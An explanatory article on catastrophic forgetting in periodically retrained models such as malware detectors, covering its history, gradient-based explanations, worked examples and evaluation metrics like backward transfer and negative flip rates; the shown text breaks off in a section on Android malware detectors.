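# Catastrophic forgetting when deployed models are repeatedly retrained

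## Why deployed models are retrained and what they can lose

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a machine-learning model on new data makes it lose much of its earlier ability. It matters most for models already in use. For example, fraud and malware keep changing, so operators periodically retrain the models that detect them, and each round of training can make a model worse at cases it used to get right. Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since the late 1980s. The field of continual learning studies how to train models on data that arrive in sequence so that they gain new skills without losing old ones.

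### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for general readers, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights, which is a fair first approximation.

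To train a malware detector, its makers need files that somebody has already labelled malicious or benign. The network computes a score for each file, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between scores and labels into a single number, small when the scores are right. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers this number. It works out, for every weight, how much a slight change would raise or lower the loss (the collection of these values is the gradient) and then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers it:

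$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training repeats the step many thousands of times. The loss covers only the examples in the training data, so nothing in the rule protects the model's performance on examples that were left out.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, starting from a finished model's weights instead of random ones. It usually takes far less computing because the model already does most of what its operators want. Between rounds of training, a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. Praising a chatbot's answer, to use Transformer's example, does not change its weights. An update is one round of retraining that produces a new version of a deployed model.

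### Five ways to respond to drift

Drift is change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. For example, fraudsters change their methods, and software companies release programs unlike last year's. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, start from the premise that a model trained on one dataset usually performs gradually worse on more recent ones. Drift does not always cause such a decline. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined 590,000 transactions for a fraud-detection experiment and found that 190 of the 428 input features had shifted between the earlier and later halves of the data, but the detector's performance showed no consistent decline.

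An operator who does see a decline has roughly five choices.

1. Leave the model frozen and accept the errors.
2. Fine-tune it on the new data only, with no protection for old skills. This is naive fine-tuning, the cheapest way to absorb new data.
3. Fine-tune it on the new data mixed with some stored or generated old examples, a remedy called replay.
4. Train a fresh model on a recent window, say the last six months, and discard everything older.
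5. Train on all old and new data together. This is joint training, and researchers use it as the yardstick for cheaper methods.

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that practitioners in industry tend to periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on all data, despite the computation this takes. They add that even continuing to train the existing network on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results. Dasari likewise calls retraining on a fixed schedule the industrial standard, though the simulator in that study retrains on a buffer of recent data rather than on all data.

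Dasari used that simulator to run 3,933 trials in which the data changed partway through a stream, with a cap on the number of retrains and a delay before each new model took effect. When the model stayed fixed between retrains, accuracy after the change varied by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the retraining policy. When the model took a small training step after every labelled example, the policy made no practical difference. The study is a single-author preprint. Its models are small linear classifiers that received the correct label at once, so the figures do not apply to large neural networks, or to malware detection, where reliable labels can take weeks.

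Regol and colleagues write the operator's problem as a sum to minimize. In slightly simplified notation, over T periods,

$$C = eN\left(\alpha r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

where r is the number of retrains, c the cost of one, N the number of predictions per period, e the cost of an error, and ℓ_t the expected error rate, in period t, of whichever model is then in service. Suppose that a retrain costs $10,000 and that the model makes a million predictions a month at ten cents per error. Then α is 0.1, and a retrain pays for itself once it has cut the error rate by ten percentage points in total, for instance by two points in each of five months. The cost c includes more than computing. Regol and colleagues count the experts who deploy and maintain the model, the collection and cleaning of data, and the added risk that comes with putting any new model into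 service.

The error rate ℓ_t in this formula covers only the data from period t. If an update ruins the model's performance on last year's data, the formula therefore does not reflect the damage until similar data return.

### What it costs to train on everything

Joint training on all old and new data would remove most of the difficulty if operators always had the resources for it, but antivirus companies may have too much data. AV-TEST, a security-testing institute, reports on its *Malware* statistics page that it receives over 450,000 new malicious programs and "potentially unwanted applications" a day. The latter category includes software that is more a nuisance than a danger. *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) reports that VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, receives more than a million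 unique pieces of software a day, including benign ones. At that rate, it would receive over a billion samples in under three years.

The total work of retraining on all past data grows faster than the archive itself. If a company updates its detector monthly on everything it has collected, the first update processes one month of data and the thirty-sixth processes thirty-six. Over three years, the updates process a total of 666 months' worth of data, compared with 36 for naive fine-tuning, which uses only each new month's data. The daily counts give an upper limit because a company need not train on every file it receives, but using a smaller sample of each month's files does not change the ratio between these totals.

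Rahman and colleagues say that antivirus companies must choose among dropping some older samples, training less often, and putting in the effort to retrain frequently on everything. If they train less often, the detector falls behind as malware changes. Dropping old samples carries a risk specific to adversarial fields, because attackers can revive old malware instead of writing new programs. Continual learning is attractive because it might let companies update the detector with each month's data without retraining on everything or losing the ability to detect older malware.

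### Drift and forgetting are different losses

People often speak of a model "degrading" in service, and the word covers two events with different causes. A frozen model does worse on new data because the world has moved. An updated model does worse on old data because its weights have moved. Invented figures for a detector first trained in January make the difference plain:

| Version of the detector | Accuracy on January's files | Accuracy on June's files |
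|---|---|---|
| January version, left frozen | 95% | 80% |
| After naive fine-tuning on June's files | 60% | 95% |

The frozen version has forgotten nothing, so it computes the same score for a January file as it did in January. Its weakness is the 80 per cent on current traffic, and the obvious remedy is more training on recent files. In the second row, that training has improved the result on current traffic but lowered the result on older files from 95 to 60 per cent. An operator who checks the detector only against current traffic sees just the right-hand column, where the update looks like a clear success.

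A model retrained from scratch on only recent data can also fail on older cases. Strictly speaking, this isn't forgetting, because the operator left those cases out and the new model never learned them. But the effect is the same for a user whose malware detector misses a five-year-old virus.

Whether a model's old competence should be protected depends on what has drifted. In Dasari's simulations, the rule that links inputs to correct answers changes, so the same input may call for the opposite answer after the change. A model that sees only the input cannot satisfy both rules, and one that kept following the old rule would be wrong. If the old rule later returns, as it does in the part of the study on recurring drift, the operator has to train for it again. Malware labels mostly stay the same, because an old virus is still a virus after new ones appear. Rahman and colleagues point out that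 a detector that can no longer recognize earlier variants reopens old vulnerabilities without the user's knowledge. Catastrophic forgetting is a defect in cases like this, where the old and new answers are compatible but the update destroys the old ones.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Early neural network researchers expected new learning to interfere with old learning, but only mildly. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes made for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

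*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network single-digit addition. They first trained it on the 17 sums that contain a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two, and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. Five trials later only 1 per cent were correct, and by the fifteenth trial none were. The early trials disrupted even 1+2 and 2+1, which belonged to both sets.

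A second experiment compared the network with people. In an earlier psychology study, volunteers had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, and at the stage where people still recalled about half of the first list, the network recalled almost none. They tried adding units, changing the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes solved the problem. They called the interference catastrophic because of this contrast with human memory.

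Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with a different family of networks and a different task, recognizing previously studied items. The networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further learning did not reliably make them better at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones, and sometimes made them worse.

These networks were tiny, and the addition experiment used very small training sets, but the effect is easy to reproduce. *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which the error rate on one addition table rose from 0 to 100 per cent after training on another.

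The loss comes from the order in which the data arrive, not from a lack of capacity in the network. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that the same network can learn both tasks when training mixes them together. French traces the loss to the single set of weights that all of a network's skills share. Those shared weights also allow the network to generalize to examples it has not seen.

The general problem is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, which van de Ven and colleagues credit to Stephen Grossberg's 1982 work. Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new things and stability is its ability to keep old ones, and measures that improve one often harm the other. A frozen model is perfectly stable but learns nothing, while naive fine-tuning is near the opposite extreme. Remedies for forgetting try to improve this trade-off, so a remedy that prevents forgetting only by preventing learning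 is no better than leaving the model alone.

### Three forms of the problem

Results on forgetting are hard to compare without knowing what each model had to do. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts experiments into three scenarios according to what information the model has when it is used. The paper calls each underlying source of data a context; for a detector, a context might be one month's files. If x is the input, y the label within a context and c the context itself, the model has to learn one of three mappings.

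In task-incremental learning, the model receives the context c along with the input x, and maps (x, c) to y. In a malware example from Rahman and colleagues, an analyst or another program has already established that a file is ransomware, and the model only has to classify it by ransomware family. New categories of malware arrive over time, but the model always receives the file's category as an input.

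In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay fixed while the inputs change, and the model maps inputs to labels with no information about the context. An example is a scanner that is updated every month and always sorts files into malicious and benign, even though the files in each category look different by the end of the year.

In class-incremental learning, new labels are added over time and the model must choose among all of them. It maps x to the pair (c, y), which is one entry in a growing list. A classifier that names the family of a malicious file works this way. Rahman and colleagues cite a count showing that the Zeus banking trojan alone has developed into 556 versions in 35 families since 2006. A classifier trained on the early versions must later distinguish them from families that did not exist when it was trained.

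A deployed detector that answers yes or no is a domain-incremental learner. If it must also name the malware family, or the program that produced a fake image, it has a class-incremental problem as well. In the task-incremental case, an operator can avoid forgetting entirely by keeping a separate network for every task and switching between them, but a deployed scanner is not told which month's malware a file resembles. It could try to infer this first, but van de Ven and colleagues doubt that doing so is always efficient, and they conclude that design alone cannot rule out forgetting in the domain-incremental case. Task-incremental benchmarks are therefore easier than the problem a deployed detector faces. When Rahman and colleagues tried 11 continual-learning methods on malware, several worked reasonably well in the task-incremental form, but none was effective in the domain-incremental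 one.

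## How new training overwrites old competence

Gradient descent computes each update only from the data included in it, so any change to old skills is a side effect, which can improve or worsen them. A short calculation gives the direction and approximate size of that change.

### One step and many steps

Let L_old be the loss on the old data and L_new the loss on the new data, with gradients g_old and g_new. In naive fine-tuning, each step subtracts ηg_new from the weights. If the step is small, the old loss changes by

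$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}}^{\top} g_{\text{new}}$$

The product on the right is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their weight-by-weight products. If it is positive, mostly the same weight changes reduce both losses, and a step on the new data also improves the old skill. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises the old loss. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls the first case synergy and the second interference.

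Taken alone, the formula predicts no forgetting at the start of an update. A deployed model has normally finished training on its old data, so its weights lie near a minimum of the old loss, where g_old is close to zero. But the first steps on new data carry the weights away from that minimum. From then on the old loss slopes back towards it, and any further step away raises the loss. To get the effect of a whole update, let Δ be the total displacement of the weights. Near an old minimum,

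$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the old loss. It records the curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights leave the minimum in each direction. Doubling the displacement quadruples the damage, while a displacement along a flat direction does none at all. Several remedies work by adding an estimate of this expression to the new loss as a penalty.

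The approximation can be inaccurate because it assumes that the old training had converged and that the curvature stays constant as the weights change. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) keeps the gradient term that the formula drops by assuming convergence, and finds that this term is what matters when the model had not learned the old task well. A detector that gets a brief round of fine-tuning every month may well be in that position. To account for changing curvature, Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, replaces H with an average of the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, which makes the formula exact for any smooth loss. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the identity is just Taylor's theorem with the remainder written out. In some of Störk's deep networks, predictions from the curvature at the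 starting point alone had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the forgetting that occurred, so the averaging matters in practice.

### An alarm with two weights

Suppose a detector computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features of a file and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5. Its weights are (0.5, 0.5). An old malicious pattern, A, has features (1, 1) and scores 1. Then a benign program, B, appears with features (1, 0.5). It scores 0.75 and triggers a false alarm, so the operator fine-tunes the detector on B alone, with a target score of 0 and half the squared error as the loss.

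The gradient of B's loss is B's score times (1, 0.5), so every step lowers w₁ twice as much as w₂. Training ends at w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = 0.2.

| Weights | Score of A (target 1) | Score of B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), before the update | 1 | 0.75 |
| (−0.1, 0.2), after fitting B alone | 0.1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2), which fits both | 1 | 0 |

The detector now misses A. The displacement is (−0.6, −0.3), and H for A's loss is a two-by-two matrix of ones, so the formula gives ½(−0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.405, which is exactly A's new loss, ½(1 − 0.1)². With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers A's score to 0.89, and the inner product of the gradients is −0.11 at the second step.

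The last row shows that two weights are enough to fit both patterns, and training could have reached that solution without harming A. A's score is the sum of the weights, so lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount leaves it at 1. Changing each weight by 1.5 in this way reaches (−1, 2). More generally, Störk states that for models with fixed features, an update does no damage to the old task if and only if it lies wholly in directions that the old data do not use. Training on B alone doesn't take this route because B's loss doesn't measure error on A. It ends at the nearest weights that fit B, which are 0.67 from the start, while the joint solution is 2.12 away. Steps confined to the harmless route would also lower B's score only a tenth as fast.

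If A and B had identical features but needed opposite answers, as in Dasari's simulations, no such route would exist.

Much of the damage came from moving B's score further than the alarm required. Halfway through the update, the weights are (0.2, 0.35), A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.375, so the detector classifies both correctly. The second half of the training lowered B's loss without changing any decision about B, and it made the detector misclassify A.

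### Why updates hit the sensitive directions

A large network has millions of weights, and near a minimum its loss is almost flat in nearly every direction. A displacement in a random direction should therefore do little harm. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured whether updates behave like random displacements, and found that they do not. They split the damage into three factors:

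$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{alignment} \times \|\Delta\|^2 \times \text{average curvature}$$

Alignment is the damage done by the actual update divided by the average damage from a random displacement of the same length. It is 1.8 in the two-weight alarm, and cannot exceed 2 with only two weights. In the deep networks that Peng and colleagues trained, it was on the order of a thousand. Nearly 10 per cent of the update, by squared length, lay along the 0.06 per cent of directions in which the old loss curved most. Random displacements of the same size caused negligible forgetting.

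The alignment persisted even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data do not fully explain it. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the weights left by the old training. Training tends to produce layers that pass on a few combinations of their inputs strongly and nearly cancel the rest. The old loss is sensitive to weight changes that affect those few combinations. The gradients of the new loss pass back through the same layers, which confine them to much the same small set of directions. Peng and colleagues prove this only for the first step of training in networks without nonlinear units, under simplifying assumptions about the data, though they also took measurements in ordinary networks. In their theory, the effect appears once a network has two layers and grows with depth, so results about single-layer models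 probably understate how badly deep ones forget.

### Layers and task similarity

Forgetting affects some layers of a network more than others. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers of three designs on five categories of photographs and then on five others. After the second round, the layers near the output responded very differently to the same images, while those near the input had barely changed. Freezing the lowest layers during the second round barely reduced accuracy on the new categories. When they instead trained the whole network and then restored the highest layers to their old weights, accuracy on the first five categories rose sharply, far more than when they restored the lowest layers. This suggests that the network could still extract the features the old task needed, and that it forgot mainly because the later layers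 had changed how they combined those features.

This justifies a simpler model in which the features stay fixed and only the final layer learns. One step on the new examples x′ then changes the score f of an old example x by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the two examples' features. If the features of old and new examples don't overlap at all, the old scores stay put. If the two datasets are identical, the overlap is large but more training does no harm. Forgetting should therefore be worst somewhere between these extremes. In the two-weight alarm the overlap of A with B is 1.5 and the overlap of B with itself is 1.25, so each step moved A's score further than it moved B's.

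The experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues fit this picture, though two of their results seem to conflict at first. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the next task also involved objects than when it involved animals. But in a network that first learned two animals and two objects together, a later task with two objects hurt the old object categories more than the animal ones. The researchers propose that the first network represented animals and objects in similar ways because it never had to distinguish them, while the mixed task forced the second network to separate them. To test this, they gave a two-category network a third category, "other", filled with miscellaneous images, and this reduced forgetting when the second task was dissimilar. When they blended the new training images with old ones in varying proportions,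 forgetting peaked at intermediate blends.

One of their experiments was domain-incremental, like updating a deployed detector. The network sorted images into six broad classes. In the second round, the "medium mammals" changed from foxes and porcupines to possums and raccoons, and the small mammals changed too. The other four classes kept the same contents, and among these the network lost more accuracy on large carnivores than on vehicles, food containers or electrical devices. By analogy, training on new benign software that resembles one old malware family would put detection of that family at greater risk than detection of other families. But the relevant measure is how similar they are in the network's internal representations, which an analyst who compares the files themselves may misjudge. Peng and colleagues' result with photographs and sentences suggests the same caution.

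### Pretraining, size and spare capacity

Developers usually pretrain modern models on a large general dataset before fine-tuning them, and this changes how much the models forget. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million pictures, then taught them two sets of five categories in turn. After learning the second set, a model with 5.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) lost about 6.5 per cent accuracy on the first. A model with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a per cent. In the earlier 2020 experiments, an unprotected network with no pretraining lost close to 40 per cent on such a sequence.

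Pretrained models also start out more accurate, which might explain why they forget less. To test this, the 2022 study cut short the first round of fine-tuning so that pretrained models started no better than models trained from scratch. The pretrained models still forgot less. Without pretraining, larger models did not clearly forget less than smaller ones. Lower feature overlap is again probably the reason, because the pretrained networks represented different categories with nearly perpendicular sets of features, and these sets were closer to perpendicular in larger networks. Most of these tests were task-incremental, which is easier, but size and pretraining also helped in a version of the domain-incremental mammal experiment.

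Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks forget less when they are trained without pretraining. The 2020 study varied network width (the number of units per layer) over a roughly tenfold range of parameter counts and found almost no effect on forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports a surprisingly large effect. An operator who trains a malware detector from scratch therefore can't count on a bigger network to prevent forgetting.

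Networks with spare capacity still forget, but a model near its capacity can also struggle to learn new material without losing old. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalizing changes to their predictions on text like the original training data. A model that had seen 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter had to trade one language against the other. Developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter than usual because small models are cheap to run, which leaves less capacity for updates. The models in these experiments had about six million parameters, so the exact ratios may not carry over to large ones.

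Marek and colleagues also found that lower learning rates during fine-tuning reduced forgetting, up to a point, but training then took proportionally more steps to reach the same result on new data. A high learning rate in the original training also helped. They link this to earlier findings that high learning rates lead to flatter minima. This agrees with the curvature formula, since the same displacement raises the old loss less where that loss is flatter. In the two-weight alarm, however, a lower learning rate would not change the outcome, because every step lies on the same line and training ends at the same weights.

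Most of this theory assumes fixed or nearly fixed features. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) works out corrections for feature changes during training in a two-layer linear network, but they hold only while the changes are small. There is still no comparable formula for a large network that reshapes its features from one update to the next.

### When old data return

How much of the old training survives a long update depends on how many weights the new data determine. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed a simplified, single-layer language model. In their theory, unprotected training that runs to convergence ends at a point that depends only on the new text. Penalties on changing the weights slow the approach to that point, while mixing in old data moves it. The two-weight alarm keeps some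 of its old training, because B fixes only one combination of the two weights and the other combination keeps its old value. A second new pattern, independent of B, would fix both weights and erase what remained of the old training.

Suppose the operator trains the alarm to convergence on A, then B, then A again, and so on. The original weights already fit A, so the first fit to B completes one cycle. It leaves A's score at 0.1, an error of 0.9. Fitting A again moves the weights to (0.35, 0.65), and the next fit to B leaves A at 0.19, an error of 0.81. Each cycle multiplies A's error by 0.9. After six cycles A scores 0.47, and the alarm still misses it. After seven A scores 0.52, and the alarm catches A even though it was last trained only on B.

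*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. In a linear model with more weights than a task needs, fitting a task to convergence moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it. If some set of weights fits every task, these moves never take the model farther from that set. The alarm's first fit to B ruined its performance on A but shortened its distance to (−1, 2), the weights that fit both tasks, from 2.12 to 2.01. The factor of 0.9 is the squared cosine of the angle between A and B, which is about 18 degrees.

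One illustration is a pedestrian detector that learns in one country at a time. If it visits every country once, in an unfavourable order, it can forget almost everything. If it keeps cycling through the same countries in a fixed order, its average error on past countries must eventually shrink towards zero. After k visits to T countries, that error is at most T²/√k, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. If the order is random, the bound doesn't grow with the number of countries, and random order also did better in a demonstration.

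Repeated training on the same tasks reverses part of the advice about similarity. After a single pass through two tasks that each have one direction left free, forgetting is worst when the angle between them is 45 degrees, which matches the finding about intermediate similarity. After seven passes, the worst angle is about 15 degrees according to Evron and colleagues' formula, close to the angle between A and B. Training on very similar tasks causes little forgetting at first, but each return to a task also repairs little of the forgetting that remains. All these guarantees hold only if one set of weights can fit every task, which is impossible if the right answer to an old input has changed.

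Deep networks show a comparable build-up. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a network to recognize five categories of photographs, then trained it on a series of unrelated tasks with scrambled images, returning to the first task at intervals. Accuracy on the original categories collapsed between returns, even when the first task came back after every five tasks. But the network kept much of what it needed to relearn those categories, and it recovered well after a single pass through the first task's data. Its accuracy after this brief retraining fell only slowly as unrelated tasks accumulated, and tended to rise if the first task kept returning.

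In a larger set of experiments, each task contained a random selection of categories, such as two of the ten handwritten digits, and the test covered all of them. During the first few tasks, the network seemed able to classify only the current pair. After hundreds of tasks, its accuracy on all ten digits had risen, in most variants, to the level of ordinary training on shuffled data. The most dependable variant blocked changes to the outputs for digits absent from the current task and left out momentum, a common technique that carries part of each training step into the next. Such blocking doesn't help a detector with only two labels, because each update normally contains both malicious and benign files.

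Naturally recurring data can thus partly substitute for replay. With ten categories and two per task, each category returns every five tasks on average. A malware detector retrained monthly would benefit similarly if a type of malware reappeared about twice a year, but not if it vanished for five years. Easy relearning is also of limited use in security, because the detector misses returning malware until the operator obtains labelled examples and retrains it.

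### The temporary drop during an update

Testing a model only before and after an update can miss a loss that occurs in between. De Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained models on seven benchmarks with several of the best continual-learning methods of the time, and tested them continually during training. When a new task began, performance on earlier tasks fell significantly and then often recovered. The researchers called this temporary drop the stability gap. It was larger when consecutive tasks were less alike.

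Forgetting can occur even when the training data include every old example. Suppose the operator of the two-weight alarm trains the detector on A and B together, with equal importance and a learning rate of 0.1. The detector already fits A perfectly, so at first the gradient comes entirely from B. A's score falls to 0.67 within about ten steps, before A's gradient is strong enough to reverse the decline. Both scores then slowly approach their targets.

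If A counts for a tenth as much as B, as it might when old examples are a small share of the training data, training reaches the same final weights, (−1, 2), but by a worse route. The false alarm on B stops at the fourth step, but the detector misses A from the seventh step to the 265th, and A's score at one point falls to about 0.25. De Lange and colleagues explain the gap in a similar way, by separating the gradient into a part that learns the new task and a part that preserves the old ones. Their analysis agreed with what they observed for replay, distillation (training a model to reproduce its earlier outputs) and penalties on weight changes, but left some questions open for methods that use stored examples to constrain the direction of each step.

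A company that trains a copy of its detector offline and releases it only after the recovery never exposes users to the drop. The danger is greater for a system that learns continuously from live data, because the weights being trained are also the ones in use. In the alarm example, such a system would let A through for more than 250 consecutive steps while its performance on the newest data looked excellent. Offline training has a smaller version of this risk if the operator ends it as soon as results on new data stop improving. In the last example, B's score is already below 0.1 by the thirtieth step, close to when A's is lowest.

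## Measuring what an update loses

An operator needs labelled test files from every earlier period, and a separate score for each period, to notice that an update has made a detector worse at recognizing old malware.

### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, arranged these scores in a matrix R. The entry R_{i,j} is the accuracy, on test data from period j, of the version that came out of training on period i. Here is an invented example for a detector that learns from one month's files at a time:

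| Version | January's files | February's files | March's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on January | 95 | | |
| After training on February | 85 | 96 | |
| After training on March | 70 | 88 | 97 |

Each row describes one version, and reading down a column shows what happens to one month's skill as training continues. Two of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's summary figures use the last row. For T periods,

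$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}, \qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

The final average is (70 + 88 + 97)/3 = 85 per cent. Backward transfer is the average change in each earlier month's score from just after the detector learned it to the end of training. January has lost 25 points and February 8, so backward transfer is −16.5 points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on earlier months. Filling in the empty cells above the diagonal is also useful, because the score of January's version on February's files measures how well it handles drift. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's third figure, forward transfer, averages such scores after subtracting the accuracy of an untrained network.

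Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured forgetting from the best score that any earlier version achieved:

$$F_j = \max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}$$

In the example, each month's best score is also its first, so average forgetting is 16.5 points. Forgetting and backward transfer differ in size when later training temporarily improves accuracy on an earlier task. In Chaudhry and colleagues' illustration, accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5. Backward transfer for that task is −0.2, but forgetting is 0.3. They also defined intransigence, the failure to learn new material, as a jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest task minus the updated model's. If joint training reached 98 per cent on March's files, the detector's intransigence would be one point.

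Papers define these terms differently. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malware, averages backward transfer over every update instead of only the last, which would give −14.3 for the matrix above. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) scores models by a loss, where lower is better, so a positive backward transfer in its results means forgetting.

### What the averages hide

Networks with similar average accuracy can have forgotten very different amounts. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each set rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 53 per cent for an unprotected network, 55 for a network with penalties on weight changes, and 56 for a collection of small separate networks, one per set. Backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier sets after training on later ones, was −8, −19 and 0 points respectively.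 The separate networks could not forget anything because each trained on only one set, but each learned its set poorly.

Backward transfer can mislead as well. The unprotected network's backward transfer fell from −8 points with one pass through each set to −40 with five, partly because it had more accuracy to lose. The published figures imply that its accuracy on each set just after learning it averaged about 61 per cent with one pass and 81 per cent with five. A forgetting score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on new data.

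Every entry in the matrix is also an average over individual files. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objected to measuring forgetting by differences in accuracy, and tracked how the model's treatment of individual samples changed. The objection matters in security because files are not interchangeable. If a program the detector used to catch infects a user's phone, the detector's new ability to catch a different program doesn't help that user.

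### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is an example that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test examples:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{old version right on } i \text{ and new version wrong on } i\right]$$

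The positive flip rate, PFR, has the same form with "right" and "wrong" exchanged. An update subtracts the negative flips from the old accuracy and adds the positive ones, so the new accuracy is the old accuracy − NFR + PFR. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, derived the link with forgetting from this. If the previous version was the best so far on the old data, then

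$$F = A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \text{NFR} - \text{PFR}$$

If some earlier version was better still, its lead over the previous version has to be added to the right-hand side.

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 old malicious files. After an update, it misses 40 of those 900 but catches 40 of the 100 it used to miss. It still catches 900, so forgetting is zero, but the negative flip rate is 4 per cent (40 of all 1,000 files). The update loses 4.4 per cent of the files that the old version caught.

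Random variation in training can cause negative flips even without new data. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same 152-layer design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, yet their results differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images, so replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5.2 per cent. A missed virus harms the user equally whether chance or new data caused the miss. To help separate the two causes, an operator can train the same update twice with different random seeds and count the flips between the resulting models.

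Accuracy also limits how many flips are possible. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed a relative rate, which divides NFR by the rate expected if the two versions made errors independently. In the example of 1,000 files, that expected rate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent, so the relative rate is 44 per cent.

Language models pose a further difficulty because many of their tests are multiple-choice, and a lucky guess before the update can turn into an unlucky one after it. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show a negative flip rate of 25 per cent without either knowing anything. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of these chance flips. For questions with k options,

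$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - A_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1 - A_{\text{new}})$$

When questions have four options and accuracy is 60 per cent both before and after the update, chance accounts for 5.3 points of the flip rate. Harmon and colleagues also calculate the most that a model could forget. A model that scores 40 per cent on four-option questions probably knows only 20 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest, so it cannot lose more than 20 points of real knowledge. The correction for chance assumes that guesses before and after the update are independent. If two versions of one model tend to make the same guesses, as they may well do, the correction subtracts too much.

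### Flips in Android malware detectors

Ghiani and colleagues measured flips in malware detectors that they updated with each new three months of data. They used two collections of Android apps. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious, and TESSERACT is larger and covers 2014 to 2018. They counted an app as malicious if at least ten VirusTotal scanners flagged it (four for TESSERACT) and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest. This removes the apps that are hardest to label, and probably many of the hardest to classify. They used 80 per cent of the apps in each period for training and 20 per cent for testing.

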